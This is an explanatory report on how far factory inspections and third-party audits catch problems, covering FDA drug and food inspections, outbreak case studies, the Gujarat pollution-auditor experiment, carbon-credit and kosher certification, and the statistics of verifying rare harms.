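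In 2006, inspectors at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib factory found incomplete testing records and an inadequate programme for testing stability, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. But Jamaica Observer's *Drug manufacturer agrees to US$500 million penalty* (2013) credits a whistleblower with revealing most of the problems. He was Dinesh Thakur, the company's director of research information and project management, according to *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers*. Thakur sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. He received about $48.6 million.

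The suit was filed in 2007 and stayed sealed until the guilty plea. By then the FDA had blocked imports of more than 30 Ranbaxy drugs and required the company to accept extra oversight from an outside firm. Nobody knows how the bad batches affected patients' health.

Thakur (2026) told a Senate committee in June that the FDA's actions between 2009 and 2024 had not deterred this kind of fraud. A few months later, inspectors found evidence supporting this complaint at two Chinese factories that made ingredients for unapproved versions of popular weight-loss drugs. According to The Straits Times' *Black mould, bugs found at Chinese plants making GLP-1 compounding agents*, staff at one factory ran across a hall with laboratory documents, stuffed them into lockers and poured product samples into sinks. Workers at the other, which the FDA had inspected only 18 months earlier, had bought ingredients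 from other factories and put their own seal of approval on them. Cases like these show that falsification continues, but not whether it has become more or less common.

### What factory inspections can detect

Factories can hide papers more easily when they know an inspection is coming. American factories usually get no notice, while foreign ones have had up to 12 weeks, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directs GAO's work on health care, told members of Congress that this notice makes investigators abroad less likely to see how a factory really operates day to day, RAPS reported.

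In March 2022 the FDA began testing how much advance notice matters in inspections in India and China. It planned about 250 inspections with at least eight weeks' notice and about 250 with 72 hours' notice or less. By May 2024 it had started 110 of the short-notice inspections, and officials expected the full comparison to take several more years. Without waiting for those results, the FDA announced on May 6, 2025 that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign factories in general and clarify its rules so that investigators refuse hotels and transport arranged by the companies they inspect.

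The FDA said in the same announcement that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even with the advance notice. The figure covers food and other products as well as drugs, and it compares only the factories that the FDA chose to visit. The agency looks for risky ones. EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge* reports a smaller gap on a milder measure, which counts any objectionable conditions. Inspectors found them in 61.9% of foreign inspections and 49.3% of American ones. The study's lead author runs a company that sells regulatory data.

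Surprise visits need more staff, and the FDA is short-staffed. In its experiment, it sent two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety, when it had usually sent one. GAO found that the agency carried out 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal year 2023, 36% fewer than in 2019. China had 487 factories subject to inspection that winter and received 90 inspections that year. Between late 2021 and June 2024, the FDA hired 105 investigators into its main pool and lost 105, many of them worn down by the travel and workload. GAO's *FDA* (2026), which covers all of the agency's work, again describes trouble recruiting, training and keeping staff.

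Figures from India show how hard it is to interpret a trend in inspection results. Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026) reports that the FDA gave drug factories its worst grade 20 times in 2024 and 11 times in 2025. But the FDA also made fewer visits, 212 instead of 284. At the 2024 rate, 212 visits would have produced about 15 worst grades, so roughly half of the fall came from the drop in visits. The rest may reflect better factories, a different choice of factories, or chance.

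*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, studied American medical devices by matching 4,767 FDA inspections at 2,244 factories with 2,863 later recalls, according to DOTmed (2017). Poor inspection results reliably predicted recalls, but the prediction became unreliable when the same investigator kept returning to the same factory. Compared with an investigator's first visit, the risk of a later recall was 21% higher after the second and 57% higher after the third, whatever grade the investigator gave.

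The researchers recommended rotating investigators, which they estimated would prevent about 100 device recalls a year. Complacency is a natural explanation for the pattern, though the FDA may also tend to send the same person back to difficult factories. A congressional committee found that some investigators almost always report problems while others rarely do, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*.

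The best evidence that inspecting drug factories matters comes from the pandemic, when the FDA paused most inspections. Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and other researchers found that the longer a factory had gone without an inspection, the worse it complied with the rules, as Eglovitch (2023) reported in *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*. But the researchers measured compliance, and two FDA officials, Smith and Ham (2025), cautioned in slides for an *IPA AGMP Workshop* that compliance may not equate directly with product quality. A factory can make good tablets despite poor records or, like Ranbaxy, keep records that look better than its drugs.

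Studies of the drugs themselves disagree about whether quality depends on where a drug is made. A study of 2,443 generics linked those made in India to a 54% higher rate of severe adverse events than American-made equivalents, according to The South First's *Indian generic drugs linked to 54 percent higher rate of severe adverse*. One of the researchers, quoted by the Kelley School of Business, blamed inspections announced in advance. India's drug industry rejected the study in Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards, quality not region dependent*. The FDA had earlier bought samples of hard-to-make drugs and tested them in its own laboratories. Its scientists concluded in *Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US* that region alone is not a reliable guide to quality, and that some American factories were no more consistent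 than Indian ones. Laboratory tests measure the drug more directly than reports of illness do, but they cover only the samples tested.

More testing of this kind would give the FDA evidence that no manufacturer had prepared. The agency has done little of it until now. In fiscal year 2025 it tested 46 different drugs, and for 29 of them it tested only one manufacturer's version, according to ProPublica. All but one passed every test. In late 2026 the agency announced that it would test more often, using drugs bought from pharmacies and wholesalers. It will post the results on its website, but it has not said how many drugs it will test or what else will happen to the makers of those that fail.

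## What do private auditors and government inspectors catch in food plants?

Private auditors and government inspectors in food plants mostly catch visible problems, such as leaks, pests, dirty equipment and missing paperwork. They are much worse at catching the bacteria that cause outbreaks. Some of the deadliest American outbreaks of this century came from plants with excellent audit scores or long records of official complaints.

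Private auditors make most of the visits to food plants. Ronald Doering, a food lawyer, reported in 2014 that nine auditing firms alone did more than 200,000 audits and inspections a year in over 100 countries. The FDA and the states that work for it inspected 10,151 American food plants in 2023, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (HHS OIG, 2025), a report by the health department's inspector general.

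### What happens on the day

| | Private audit | FDA inspection | USDA meat inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Usually once a year or season | By law, every three years for high-risk American plants and every five for others | Every carcass at slaughter, and at least once a shift in processing plants |
| Notice | Usually given | None in the United States, usually some abroad | Inspectors come every working day |
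| Length | A few hours to a few days | One to four days in the United States, two to five abroad | Part or all of each shift |
| Testing | Usually none, though auditors read the plant's own results | Sometimes swabs and samples | Regular product samples, and swabs in some plants |
| Who gets the findings | The plant, which passes them to buyers | The FDA and the plant | The USDA and the plant |
| Power to stop production | None | Yes | Yes |

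A private auditor, usually paid by the plant, walks through it with a manager, interviews staff, reads records and fills in a checklist. Under BRCGS, a widely used standard that began with British retailers, an audit typically lasts two or three days, and the auditor should spend about half of it in the production areas. Other audits are shorter. *Audits and inspections are never enough* (Powell, Erdozain and colleagues, 2013) reports that AIB International, an American auditing firm, considers more than 300 items in a typical audit. An auditor who covers 300 items in an eight-hour day has about a minute and a half for each.

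A private auditor can't demand records or close a plant. Neither the auditor nor the plant has to tell a regulator about a problem, even one serious enough for the plant to fail the whole audit. Powell and colleagues add that buyers often don't read the audit reports closely.

Like a private auditor, an FDA investigator walks through the plant and watches how people work, but the investigator also has legal powers. The average inspection of a high-risk American plant costs about $28,600, according to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections* (2025). USDA inspectors can stop production sooner than the FDA can, because a plant can't sell meat without their approval. They check equipment before work starts, read the records the plant keeps under its hazard-control plan (HACCP), and write a noncompliance report whenever they find a violation.

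### Peanuts: a top rating and no look at the test results

Peanut Corporation of America made peanut butter and paste that other companies put into their own products. In March 2008 an AIB auditor visited its plant in Blakely, Georgia, on a date the company knew in advance, and rated the plant's food safety "SUPERIOR".

Customers began falling ill with *Salmonella* later that year. Powell and colleagues count 691 illnesses in 46 states and Canada, and nine deaths. In January 2009 the company began a recall that grew to more than 3,900 products from over 350 companies.

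The auditor was an expert in fresh produce and did not know that peanuts could carry *Salmonella*. Federal investigators later found the company's own test results, which showed the bacteria in its products as early as June 2007, nine months before the audit. State inspectors had also visited the plant and found only minor problems.

Peanut Corporation of America might have given false test results to an auditor who asked for them. A court later sentenced its former chief executive, Stewart Parnell, to 28 years in prison for his part in knowingly shipping contaminated food. But a more suspicious visitor could still have noticed problems at the plant, which employees called "a dump". Powell and colleagues write that buyers who audited the company themselves found problems that the hired auditors had missed. One of these buyers, Nestlé, decided not to use the company as a supplier.

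### Cantaloupes: a high score on the wrong checklist

On July 25, 2011, a private auditor gave the packing shed at Jensen Farms in Colorado 96 points out of 100. People started falling ill within about a week. The farm's cantaloupes carried *Listeria*, a bacterium especially dangerous to old people, newborns and pregnant women. The outbreak sickened 147 people in 28 states. Thirty-three died and a pregnant woman miscarried, according to HealthDay's *Cyclospora Boosts Fears That Deadlier Foodborne Outbreaks Are Ahead* (2026).

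FDA investigators who went to the shed that September found pools of water on the floor and second-hand washing equipment that was designed for potatoes and hard to clean. The auditor had noted in the audit report that the farm put no disinfectant in its wash water, which was one of the main weaknesses. The FDA recommended disinfectant at the time but did not require it, and leaving it out barely affected the audit score.

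Powell and colleagues suggest that the industry's standards were too weak against *Listeria* because earlier research on melons had focused on *Salmonella*. If so, a more diligent auditor using the same checklist could have given a similar score.

An audit can also be too narrow. In 2007 the snack Veggie Booty caused a *Salmonella* outbreak after AIB had rated the plant that made it "excellent". The audit did not cover the plant's ingredient suppliers.

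### Liverwurst: 69 reports and an open plant

State inspectors working under an agreement with the USDA visited the Boar's Head plant in Jarratt, Virginia, daily. In the year to early August 2024 they wrote 69 noncompliance reports, which described mould, insects, old meat residue on equipment and puddles of blood on the floor. A USDA review in 2022 had already found major deficiencies at the plant.

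The plant was still running in July 2024, when investigators traced a *Listeria* outbreak to its liverwurst and Boar's Head recalled more than seven million pounds of meat. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually counted 61 illnesses in 19 states and ten deaths. Boar's Head closed the plant that September and stopped making liverwurst.

Inspectors normally close a noncompliance report after checking that the plant has fixed the particular fault, such as residue on a machine. A plant can therefore accumulate dozens of closed reports without anyone deciding that the plant as a whole is unfit to operate. After the outbreak, the USDA promised more *Listeria* testing and closer review of plants with repeated problems.

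The FDA visits plants far less often than private auditors do, and it has similar trouble acting on what it finds. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 769 serious violations that the FDA had recorded in food plants between 2017 and 2023. In 91% of cases, inspectors did not return within six months to see whether the plant had fixed the problem. The pandemic explains some of the delay, but the inspector general had made the same complaint in 2017. At one Florida plant, the FDA found *Listeria* on four inspections in a row.

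Companies can also miss warnings in their own test results. In 2008 deli meat from Maple Leaf Foods in Canada caused 57 illnesses and 22 deaths, by Powell and colleagues' count. The plant had satisfactory marks from federal inspectors and took more than 3,000 swabs and other environmental samples a year. Some tested positive for *Listeria* in the months before the outbreak, but the company missed the pattern and had no duty to report the positive results. An expert panel concluded that the bacteria had probably been living deep inside the slicing machines, in places that the manufacturer's cleaning instructions did not reach.

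### Would another inspector have written the same report?

Most research on how reliable food inspectors are concerns restaurants, which are easier to study than factories because there are so many of them. Powell and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 inspections in Tennessee, in which restaurants that caused outbreaks had scored no differently from the rest. A study in Miami-Dade County found much the same. In Massachusetts, a state auditor found that inspectors in the same district might disagree about what counted as a risk.

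The number of violations inspectors cite also depends on their schedules. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors cited more violations after visiting a place with poor or worsening compliance, and fewer as the day went on. Citations fell by 3.2% with each further inspection that day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, and by 5.1% when a visit was likely to keep the inspector past the end of the shift. At 3.2% per inspection, the fourth restaurant of the day would get about 9% fewer citations than if the inspector had gone there first.

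Those effects are small enough that better scheduling would not fix a bad inspection system. Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors' schedules could end many violations* (2018) reported a more hopeful estimate from Ibanez and Toffel, that removing the biases could prevent 19 million illnesses and nearly 51,000 hospitalizations. Both figures are about 40% of the CDC's annual estimates for all foodborne disease in the United States. A reduction that large is hard to believe, especially if restaurant scores predict outbreaks as poorly as they did in Tennessee. An extra citation prevents illness only if it concerns something dangerous and the restaurant then fixes it.

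### Prevented outbreaks leave no record

Defenders of audits and inspections can reply that the public hears about plants that passed and then poisoned people, but rarely about plants that cleaned their drains because an auditor was coming. Powell and colleagues partly agree, writing that because most food businesses undergo some kind of check, nearly any business behind an outbreak will have had one.

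The arithmetic supports the defenders, because audits can provide useful information even if most outbreaks come from plants that passed. Suppose that 95% of plants pass their audits, and that a plant that fails is twice as likely to cause an outbreak. About 90% of outbreaks would still come from plants that had passed. Three notorious cases can show how checks fail, but not how often. Measuring that would require comparing outbreak rates among plants with high and low scores, and in 2013 Powell and colleagues knew of no study that had done so.

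Direct evidence that inspection reduces illness is thin. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20% after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their inspection grades. In 2019 Daniel Ho and other researchers re-examined the policy and found no such effect. They attributed the apparent drop to a *Salmonella* outbreak that had raised admissions beforehand. Both studies measured the effect of publishing grades rather than of inspection itself, since the county was already inspecting restaurants.

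There is better evidence that people follow rules more closely when someone is watching. In 2010 the beef company JBS began a trial of cameras that let outside auditors observe workers at any hour. Powell and colleagues report that compliance at the pilot plant improved within days and stayed above 99%. The trial covered only one plant and did not measure whether the beef made fewer people ill. Similarly, the drug factories that went longer without inspections during the pandemic complied less well.

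The FDA has not measured whether its rules for preventing outbreaks reduce illness, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2026). The agency issued nine sets of these rules after the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 required it to focus on prevention. It created an office in 2024 to do this kind of evaluation, but the office no longer existed after the government's staff cuts in 2025.

The HHS inspector general found that the number of food plants with serious violations in FDA inspections fell from 614 in 2004 to 56 in 2023. Fewer visits explain only part of the recent decline, because the share of inspected plants with such violations also fell, from 1.8% in 2017 to 0.6% in 2023. Plants may have become cleaner, or inspectors may have become less likely to find or report serious problems. The inspector general asked the FDA to find out which.

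### Plants that nobody visits

Government inspectors can find problems only in the plants they visit. GAO found that the FDA has not met the legal timetable for inspecting American food plants since fiscal year 2018. It missed about 7% of the high-risk plants that were due for a visit in 2019 and 49% in 2021, during the pandemic. The backlog continued after the lockdowns. According to HHS OIG, 26% of the high-risk plants that operated throughout 2021 to 2023 had no inspection in those three years.

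Even these figures overstate how much the agency inspects, because it counts attempted inspections. In nearly a third of the domestic visits counted towards its targets, the investigator could not complete an inspection, often because the plant was idle or had gone out of business. Between 2017 and 2023, investigators found thousands of plants that were seasonal or temporarily shut, and 88% of those did not get a completed inspection later in the period.

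The gap is far wider abroad. The 2011 law set a target that rose to 19,200 foreign inspections a year, but the FDA averaged 917 from 2018 to 2023. Officials call the target unrealistic. In 2023 they calculated that 4,695 a year would be about right, but they did not send the analysis to Congress or use the number in their own planning. At an average of $38,700 each, 4,695 foreign inspections would cost about $182 million, more than the $156 million the agency spent inspecting American food plants in 2023.

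The FDA had 432 food investigators in July 2024, only 20 of them dedicated to foreign work. Nearly a quarter of the 432 could already retire, and training a new one takes about two years. The 2025 job cuts spared investigators but removed more than half of the staff who booked their travel, according to PBS News' *Cyclospora outbreak followed years of declining FDA foreign inspections* (2026). Foreign food inspections fell by 17% that fiscal year, to 1,140. CBS News' *Farm linked to cyclosporiasis outbreak hadn't been inspected in 7 years* (2026) gives a figure of just under 1,000, but counts only inspections for biological hazards.

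In the summer of 2026 the FDA identified iceberg lettuce from Taylor Farms de Mexico as the source of an outbreak of *Cyclospora*, a parasite that causes prolonged diarrhoea. More than 12,000 people fell ill, according to IBTimes UK's *FDA Completed Just 5% of Foreign Food Inspection Target* (2026). The FDA had last inspected the farm in 2019 and found no violations. Mexican authorities said that they had found nothing wrong either. Investigators later detected the parasite in a wastewater tank and a drainage ditch, but this does not establish how it reached the lettuce. An inspection in 2025 might or might not have caught the problem.

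GAO tracks the FDA's response to its recommendations on the web page for *Food Safety* (January 2025), its report on these shortfalls. By June 2026 the FDA had adopted procedures to avoid wasted trips to closed plants and had set up a group to reassess how many foreign inspections it needs. The agency had no detailed plan for measuring whether its inspections are effective.

The FDA is also handing more routine domestic inspections to the states, while keeping foreign, high-risk and non-routine ones for itself, according to National Law Review's *FDA Continues Shift of Inspections to States and Development of AI Tools* (2026). State inspectors had visited both the Blakely peanut plant and the Jarratt meat plant, but this doesn't show that they are worse than federal inspectors, who have plenty of failures too. The shift does make the FDA even more dependent on states to pass on what their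 inspectors see.

### Certifiers who must report to the FDA

Congress also sought to extend the FDA's reach by using private auditors. Under a programme created by the 2011 law, the FDA recognizes accreditation bodies, and these accredit the certifiers that audit foreign food plants and farms. According to the FDA's *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2025), an importer whose foreign suppliers are all certified can apply for faster entry at the border, and the agency can require a certificate before it admits a food it considers risky.

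The programme corrects two weaknesses of ordinary private audits by requiring certifiers to arrive unannounced and to notify the FDA immediately if they find a condition that could seriously endanger public health. An auditor who saw *Salmonella* results like those in Blakely would have to tell the FDA, not just record them in a report that the buyer might never read.

Few companies seem to want this certification. The Packer's *FDA approves three participants in the Voluntary Qualified Importer Program* reported that three importers were in the fast-entry scheme at the time. In planning documents, the FDA assumes 25 accreditation bodies and 208 certifiers, but these are estimates for calculating paperwork, not a count of who has joined. It also assumes that only 75 of roughly 200,000 foreign food exporters will need a mandatory certificate in a given year. The law also lets the FDA accredit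 certifiers itself, but it had never done so by July 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).

The most likely reason is that most exporters gain little from the official programme. An ordinary audit already satisfies the supermarket, and its auditor has no duty to notify the FDA. An exporter who chooses the official programme accepts a stricter auditor, but the importer gets the benefit of faster border clearance.

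## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal, at least for pollution, where researchers have run a large experiment. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories had chosen and paid reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

### The Gujarat experiment

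Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that looked strict on paper. Auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution and reported to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit team members needed degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering. No audit firm could audit the same plant more than three years running, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

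Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit. A full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The board thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement.

With the board's cooperation, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers picked each plant's auditor by lot and paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and usually leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days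 after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that these back-checks would happen but not where.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant and averaged the differences. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

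The colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants near the end of 2010 to learn how truthful ordinary auditors were. Nobody warned the auditors or passed these results to the board. The table compares the two groups at that point. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
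| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors wrongly put within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

Auditors hired by the plants seem to have invented numbers that were low enough to pass but not so low that they would attract attention. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean plant would have had no reason to make it look dirtier, so some auditors probably took no measurements at all.

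In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned them than at their other plants, so the new system did not simply attract more honest firms.

### What the plants did about their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants with assigned auditors polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, which shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

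The worst polluters made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. When the board's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

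Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that the effect might fade after two years if back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

### Which part of the package worked?

The experiment can't show which part of the package worked, because the plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks all at once. The accuracy bonus started a year later, and reported pollution jumped at that point among plants with assigned auditors but not among the others. This suggests the bonus had an effect, but the researchers did not randomize it separately, so something else may have changed at the same time.

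They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not back-checked can pocket the extra money. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with back-checks. Assigning auditors by lot will not make them measure if the fee does not cover the cost of measuring.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and double-checking of audits in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit organization that supported the study. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national audit rules that also require random assignment and forbid auditors to have financial interests in the projects they audit. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they do not mention the conflict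 of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid. One clause also refers to audits that the project's developer assigns, which seems to conflict with random assignment.

### When does honesty pay?

A simple model shows how the parts fit together. A firm that cares only about money complies with a rule when:

chance of detection × penalty > saving from cheating

Suppose a factory saves $50,000 by not treating its waste, and the penalty is $400,000. On average, the factory gains by cheating if its chance of being penalized is below 12.5%. Suppose also that an auditor would notice the untreated waste nine times out of ten, but reports only one in ten of the violations it notices. The factory's chance of being penalized is then 9%, so it cheats. If the auditor reports eight in ten, the chance rises to 72% and the factory treats its waste.

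The auditor faces a similar choice, and tells the truth when:

chance of a back-check × loss from exposure > value of keeping the client

If the client is worth $100,000 to the auditor and exposure would cost the auditor $500,000, the chance of a back-check has to exceed 20% to deter a false report. The rate in Gujarat was coincidentally also 20%. Auditors there had less to gain from pleasing a plant that could not rehire them, so a lower rate might have been enough.

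The client's value matters as much as the rate of checking. If the same client were worth $400,000, back-checks would have to cover more than 80% of audits. An auditor with few possible clients, as in frontier AI, may depend heavily on each one.

The calculation assumes that a back-check always exposes a lie. If back-checks expose only half of lies, the required rate doubles to 40%. If they expose only one in five, an auditor who lies would still break even when every audit is back-checked. The penalty also has to grow with the number of lies. An auditor who lies for ten such clients protects $1 million of business, so a single $500,000 fine would not deter the auditor even if discovery were certain.

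Real auditors may not make this calculation. The psychologist Max Bazerman and others have argued that auditors deeply involved with a client cannot stay impartial, even if they mean to be honest. The Gujarat results suggest that incentives also matter, since the same audit firms reported differently once their incentives changed. But a one-day visit to a textile plant creates weaker ties than years of work on a company's accounts.

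### What carries over to food and drugs?

Private food auditing has the same basic arrangement as the old Gujarat system. Lytton and McAllister (2014) explain in *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* that the supplier usually pays the auditor and wants a certificate at the lowest price, which gives auditors a reason to be less rigorous. They say some auditors look less hard for problems, and some play down the risk of the problems they find. They consider this conflict of interest a structural feature of any system in which the audited party pays.

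Food audit prices have also been low. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Food inspectors didn't stop outbreaks* (2009), a summary of reporting by The New York Times, reported that the cheapest food audits cost about $1,000, while an FDA inspection cost $8,000. This suggests that many suppliers were not looking for rigorous audits, though it doesn't prove that the cheap ones were worthless, since an FDA inspection may be more thorough than a buyer needs.

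Back-checks would be harder in food than for smokestack emissions, where two honest people who measure ten days apart should get broadly similar results. *Salmonella* can be on a conveyor belt on Monday and gone by Thursday, and food inspectors' judgments vary, so a different finding by a second auditor does not necessarily mean the first one lied. Judging auditors on many audits together would help, because honest errors tend to cancel out while favours to clients all bias the results in the same direction. Back-checkers could also concentrate on facts that do not change in a week, such as the design of the washing equipment or the plant's past test results.

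Paying auditors differently would not make them more knowledgeable. Better incentives might have prompted the auditor at the Blakely peanut plant to read up on peanuts, but the auditor at Jensen Farms would still have had the wrong checklist.

Someone also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up when the board could see how dirty they were, because the board already regularly punished extreme violations. The inspectors' reports on the Boar's Head plant did not lead to a similar clean-up.

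A drug company does not choose its FDA reviewers, so the main opportunity for back-checks is in the evidence the company supplies. A second laboratory can test tablets from the same batch within days. Checking a stability test, the kind that Ranbaxy falsified, may take months because the drug has to age. A clinical trial would be even harder to check because nobody can repeat it with the same patients once they have been treated. Inspectors have to compare the company's data with hospital records instead.

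### Evidence from factories and carbon credits

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company. The auditors looked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. At a given factory, they reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer paid (about 5.9 instead of 6.5). They reported 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before.

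Payment was one of several influences on how many violations auditors reported, and may not have been the largest. Mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations than all-male teams, and a team whose best-trained member had taken seven extra courses reported about one more violation per audit. Auditors found slightly more violations on surprise visits than on announced ones, but the difference could have been due to chance.

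Short and colleagues could count only the violations that auditors recorded, because nobody rechecked the factories to find the true number. Buyers usually decided who paid for an audit, so payment was not randomly assigned. Interviews gave no sign that buyers based this decision on a factory's record, but factories may still have differed in unobserved ways depending on who paid.

The 8% gap looks small compared with the false reporting in Gujarat. This may be because the buyer nearly always decided which factories to audit, so factories that paid for their audits had less chance to shop around for a lenient auditor. If so, who chooses the auditor may matter more than who pays. But the two studies measured very different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

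Carbon credits have prompted a similar dispute. Companies buy these credits to offset their emissions, and auditors check whether the projects behind them deliver the promised reductions. Cynthia Giles and Cary Coglianese studied 95 projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits. All 95 had passed an audit and were listed with Verra, the largest registry. According to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets* (2025), 64% of the Verra-approved auditors still active in December 2024 had validated at least one of these projects. Giles described this as evidence of "a structural problem with the auditing program" in Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025).

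Verra, the registry, objects in *Beyond the Headlines* that Giles and Coglianese picked, from a total of 2,485 projects, ones they already knew to be bad. That is a fair objection to the 64% figure. If 95 bad projects were scattered at random among the 2,485, an auditor who had validated 25 projects would have about a 62% chance of having passed at least one bad one. The 64% is good evidence that the failures were not the work of a few rogue auditors, but it doesn't measure how often auditors get a project wrong. The number of bad projects may also be well above 95, since researchers have not examined every project.

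### When reputation keeps auditors honest

Defenders of private auditing argue that auditors depend on their reputation, so a lenient one will eventually lose business. Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, gives two examples of certifiers that have remained reliable even though the companies they check pay them.

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) grew out of tests of electrical equipment and building materials that American fire insurers began funding in 1895. From 1916, manufacturers' fees were its only income. It charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed, rotated inspectors in its larger regions, and sent its test results for approval to councils whose members had no commercial interest in the product. Fire insurers made coverage depend on the use of UL-approved materials, so manufacturers had less use for a certificate from a laxer auditor.

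Lytton's other example is kosher food. In 1925 New York City officials estimated that 40% of the meat sold there as kosher was not. Large certification agencies later made the trade in packaged foods far more orderly. The largest, the Orthodox Union, pays its inspectors fixed salaries, and client companies pay the central office rather than the inspector. Each year it certifies about half a million products, investigates around 500 questionable uses of its symbol and acts on about 50 of them. These are the agency's own figures, and the count of investigations may miss mistakes that nobody noticed. Lytton acknowledges that there is no objective benchmark for either organization's overall performance.

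In both cases, the people who relied on the certificate knew the certifier's name and cared whether it was strict. Insurers cared because they had to pay for fires. Observant Jews regard eating non-kosher food as a serious religious matter, and they pass on news about lax agencies. Kosher agencies publish alerts about their own mistakes because customers trust them more when they do.

Shoppers don't know which firm audited the farm that grew their lettuce, and illness is difficult to trace. Robert LaBudde, a consultant to food companies, told The New York Times that it was rare for tracing to lead to trouble, "like a meteor strike". In the model, reputation acts like a back-check, except that false reports are discovered by accident. If only one false report in 100 is discovered, honesty pays for an auditor with a $100,000 client only if being caught would cost the auditor more than $10 million.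 Few food auditors have that much to lose over one farm.

Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that more accurate auditors in Gujarat could charge more, but reputation was not enough to keep audits there reliable. They suggest that auditors have better incentives in a market with only a few large firms, but add that concentration has not kept reporting reliable in the United States without regulatory oversight. Lytton's example of competition driving standards down is the credit rating agencies, which gave favourable ratings to mortgage securities that proved worthless. UL has lost some of its market to rivals, and in 2012 it moved its testing and certification into for-profit businesses, though Lytton still describes it as the leader in fire safety.

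Lawsuits can add to the cost of a bad audit. Lytton cites research that attributes the thoroughness of product-testing laboratories to liability and to their income from testing. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence* argues that food auditors should face the same pressure. Victims would still have to trace their illness to the plant and show that the audit was careless. A small audit firm also can't pay more than its assets and insurance will cover, so a $50 million claim may deter it no more than a $500,000 one. But its insurer would have good reason to check how it conducts audits.

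## How can a safety claim be verified when the product cannot be tested enough?

Nobody, not even an honest auditor, has enough product, money or volunteers to prove by testing that a serious harm is very rare. Drug and food regulators therefore also check how a company makes the product, require a safety margin where they understand what causes the harm, and watch for injuries after the product goes on sale.

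### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 3,000 people and none of them suffers liver failure. The drug may be harmless to the liver, or 3,000 people may have been too few to reveal the harm. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n people escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how high the risk could be and still leave a 5% chance of a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

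Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small risk, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

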